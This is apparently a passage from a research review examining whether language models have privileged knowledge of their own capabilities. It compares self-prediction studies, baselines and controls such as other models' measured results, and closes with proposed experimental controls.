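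Each evaluation has several conditions, and the model predicts its rate in each. In the knowledge evaluation, called Capability, a condition is an exam subject from MMLU and the rate is the share of 20 questions the model gets right. The researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They then kept the information the same and changed whom the question was about or who answered it.

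| Basis for the prediction | All evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Description only, asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Description only, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Its own earlier results, asked about itself | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| The same results, read by a different model | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
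| Exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | +0.53 | +0.83 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself did not. With the exact items, the difference between the "you" question and the general one was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03). A model's record also helped an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, more than it helped the model that had produced it.

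The +0.35 figure overstates the advantage of other models' answers because it comes from averaging several models, which removes some of the noise in each. In a fairer comparison of single models, a model's answers correlated on average at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with another model's, so they described the other model almost as well.

The general question is an imperfect control when the model can see the items. A model might try an exam question, notice that it is struggling and predict that AI agents would fail. Its answer would then use information about itself even though the question didn't ask about it. In a preliminary test, the researchers asked models to predict the scores of other models by name. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Equal scores on the two questions therefore don't rule out self-knowledge.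 The comparison between models is more reliable, and in the final test on Capability it again showed only a small difference, with +0.43 for a model's own results and +0.40 for other models'.

The word "you" did affect how high the predictions were. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On Capability, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. When given the exact items, they overestimated their own accuracy by 7 points and AI agents' accuracy by 5, so most of that overconfidence was not specific to predictions about themselves.

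### How much there was to know

The Capability result says less about self-knowledge than it seems to, because the models found mostly the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation between subjects was specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's results and the average of the other models' results. The ceiling, c, is the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect, given that 20 questions measure accuracy only roughly. For Capability, the share was about 4% and r was 0.83, which implies a ceiling of about 0.85. Someone who knew exactly how one model departed from the shared pattern could therefore raise the correlation only from 0.83 to 0.85, an improvement that an experiment of this size could easily miss.

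The models' own predictions were far below either figure, so they mostly lacked knowledge of which subjects are hard for AI systems. This conclusion is tentative, because predicting a score requires a model to judge whether its answers are correct. It could know exactly what it would answer and still predict badly. Averaging over 20 questions also hides differences between individual questions, where a model might know more about itself.

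The demographic-bias evaluation is a better test of self-knowledge, because about three-quarters of the variation there was specific to a model. Predictions from the exact items reached +0.26 whether the question was about the model or about AI agents in general. Across all the evaluations, models' predictions about themselves added a little to what could be predicted from other models' results, with a correlation of +0.12 after controlling for those results. But this could also be because the models understood the items in ways that the other models' results didn't capture.

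Leading models were not detectably better than smaller ones at reporting on themselves. The estimated difference was +0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so the study can't rule out a modest improvement.

### Training models to predict themselves

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024), which trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second word. It also trained other models to make the same predictions from the same records of those models' behaviour. The models predicted their own answers better than the other models did, which suggests that the models predicting themselves used something besides the records. But the advantage appeared mostly in simple settings and often did not extend to tasks unlike those in training.

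Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting properties of its own responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 43%. But the training hardly improved the same models' predictions of how they behave across situations. Llama's correlation went from +0.18 to +0.19 and Qwen's from +0.13 to +0.20.

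One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that the activations that produce a response already contain information about its second word, so training only has to connect that information to a report, while a rate across many situations is not represented in any single run. The chance of solving a particular problem falls between these two cases, because it concerns one prompt, but a long solution may depend on steps the model hasn't yet taken.

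When researchers instead trained models on the models' own measured rates, the training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training, as they do when they train models to decide which problems they can solve.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports evidence for self-knowledge without such training. It tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps to predict its other behaviour, then replaced the explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family tested. Reasoning models may have had this advantage because they could see their reasoning traces, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write traces, had it too. The advantage doesn't necessarily require a model to observe itself. For example,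 a model with a mistaken belief may state it in an explanation and also rely on it in related answers.

### Predicting right and wrong answers

Two studies tested whether models have an advantage in predicting which of their own answers will be correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU questions. When the models saw only the question, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been right about as often. We therefore can't tell from these percentages whether either model had useful information about Llama.

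When the models were also shown the answers, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. This is a reason to compare models of similar ability. Otherwise, even if a weaker model has real self-knowledge, a stronger model could predict the weaker one's success more accurately just by spotting its mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues also trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past results of eight models. It then distinguished Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.890. The AUROC was 0.857 when Qwen3-8B was trained only on Llama's results, and 0.805 using Llama's stated confidence. Much of the skill of predicting success therefore carries over from one model to another.

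If models find the same questions difficult, that could still hide a smaller amount of self-knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's on the same question. Over all questions, a model's own activations had little or no advantage in most comparisons. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions, so a probe using the other model's activations could do well by learning when that other model would succeed.

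The researchers therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but they still had none on mathematics.

This test exaggerates how useful the factual advantage would be in practice, because on these questions anything in the other model's activations that reveals its own success leads to the wrong prediction. But for the advantage to appear at all, a model's activations must contain some information specific to that model. The researchers suggest that this information comes from recalling facts, since different models remember different ones.

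The mathematics result is more relevant to the limits of reasoning, and it is discouraging. However, the probes used activations from the end of the question, before the model had begun to solve the problem. Signs of whether a model can solve a problem might appear in its activations only once it starts working on the solution.

### Decisions instead of statements

A model trained on human writing may have learned how people talk about their confidence, so *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) looked at models' decisions instead of what they said. The approach comes from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a test they expect to fail.

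In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. The model first sees examples of how well the teammate does. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, and so could check whether it chose to answer the ones it had got right. The questions covered science and general facts, and were either multiple-choice or short-answer.

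A model could also make good choices by delegating anything that looks difficult. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, question length, the share of unusual characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many of the 17 models still kept more of the questions they could answer. The effect was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3 after the controls, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. It was generally stronger in newer models. Where a model's answer probabilities were available, Ackerman also tested whether it delegated the questions on which those probabilities were most evenly spread. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so models may use an internal sign of uncertainty that doesn't reliably track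 whether they are correct.

Some of the failures may have had little to do with self-knowledge. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate who had always been right. When models kept a question, their answer differed from their original one nearly 30% of the time, so the original result was only a rough guide to what they could do during the game.

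The controls cover what looks hard and what people find hard, but they omit what other AI models get wrong, which is the most important comparison here. A model that delegated the questions most models fail would seem to know its own limits. Adding other models' results as a control would test for this without rerunning the game.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell what it would have answered. The model sees a question from the earlier test without its old answer, is told that the answer was wrong, and has to choose again. To avoid repeating its mistake, it has to work out what it probably said. Some answers change just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt said that the answer had been lost. The score is

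(change when told it was wrong − change when told it was lost) / (100% − change when told it was lost)

If a model changed 60% of its answers in the first case and 20% in the second, it would score 40/80, or 0.5. Some recent models had modest success. Some seemed to use strategies that didn't require self-knowledge, but none of the alternatives Ackerman tested explained the GPT models' results. The models that did well here did not always do well at delegating, so predicting an answer and judging whether it is right may be separate skills.

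### Learning from unreliable feedback

A model might also learn its limits from experience, as people do. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, which each answered 50 questions per session over 50 sessions. The questions came from 20 MMLU subjects. A simulated user gave feedback on each answer. This feedback was reliable in three subjects, but in the others the user sometimes accepted wrong answers or gave no clear verdict. The model then read the session's questions and feedback and estimated its accuracy in each subject.

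The score is 1 minus the average error of these estimates, so 1 is perfect. The table compares these estimates with those the model makes without any feedback, and with a baseline that uses the overall share of positive feedback as the estimate for every subject.

| Model | Actual accuracy | No feedback | After reading feedback | Same average for every subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.800 |
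| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.7% | 0.719 | 0.821 | 0.777 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | 0.904 | 0.568 | 0.774 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | 0.670 | 0.732 | 0.715 |

Reading the feedback made the estimates worse for 15 of the 18 models. For 14 models, the single average also beat four statistical methods that estimated each subject separately. The average contains no information about which subjects a model is good at, so a high score doesn't show that a model knows its strengths and weaknesses. A session averages only two or three questions per subject, so differences between subjects are hard to estimate when some feedback is missing.

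Missing feedback lowered scores more than wrong feedback did. Counting the positive responses across each model's combined sessions gave an average score of 0.852. Correcting the wrong responses raised it to 0.886, and filling in the missing ones raised it to 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 when given a complete and correct list of results, but 0.715 when 30% of the results were reversed. All 18 models could repeat their accuracy in each subject if the prompt stated it. A model that describes its limits correctly may therefore only be repeating its records.

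Without feedback, 11 of the 18 models underestimated their accuracy on average, unlike the overconfident models in most studies of forecasting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its accuracy the most, by 68 percentage points. Its average estimate was about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options, so it may have misunderstood the request.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether results on the first four questions in each subject helped to predict results on the next four, in six combinations of models and settings. Separate estimates for each subject predicted better than a single average in two of the six combinations, and the models' estimates without feedback did so in one. The study did not compare these estimates with other models' results, which Blandfort and Pawar found to predict performance on MMLU subjects very well.

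### Yes-or-no tests of knowledge boundaries

Benchmarks of self-awareness often leave out such comparisons too. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of "knowledge boundaries" with 453 very hard questions. A model answers each question and, in a separate conversation, answers yes or no to whether it can get that question right. The score is the share of questions on which the yes or no matches whether the model's answer was correct.

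On hard questions, a model can score well by always predicting that it will fail. If it gets 30% of them right, it scores 70%. The benchmark gives 20.2% as the score for random responses, but a model that guessed at random whether it would succeed would match the outcome about half the time. A model could therefore beat the stated baseline without any self-knowledge.

The researchers also report that even the lowest-scoring of three groups of people outscored the typical model on the benchmark's measure of self-awareness by 50.6%. But the human score combines knowledge boundaries with recognising one's own writing, and the researchers gave everyone 100% for recognising their own writing after all three people in a pilot study scored perfectly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether people know their limits better than models do.

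### Controls for a claim of self-knowledge

A model that claims to know its reasoning limits could be relying on several other kinds of information. Each calls for a different control.

| What the model might be using | Control |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of what AI systems find hard | Compare its forecasts with other models' results as well as its own |
| A general description of AI systems | Ask the same question about AI agents in general and about another named model |
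| Records of its earlier results | Give the same records to a model of similar ability |
| An attempt at the problem | Let the other model attempt the problem too, or make both forecast immediately |
| Training on its own past behaviour | Measure its ability again after the training |

These controls can't reveal self-knowledge if the models succeed and fail on the same problems. Researchers could therefore give two models of similar ability the same reasoning problems, with several attempts at each, and keep those that one model usually solves and the other usually doesn't. Each model would then predict which of these problems it would solve.

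In the example with A and B, this leaves the ten problems that only A solves and the ten that only B solves. Anyone who makes the same forecasts for both models will average an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these 20 problems, however much they know about difficulty, because each problem is solved by one model and failed by the other. If the models' forecasts about themselves averaged clearly more than 0.5, at least one model's forecasts would have to contain information specific to that model. Comparing the models' forecasts with those of an outsider who had both models' earlier results would then show whether that information was privileged.
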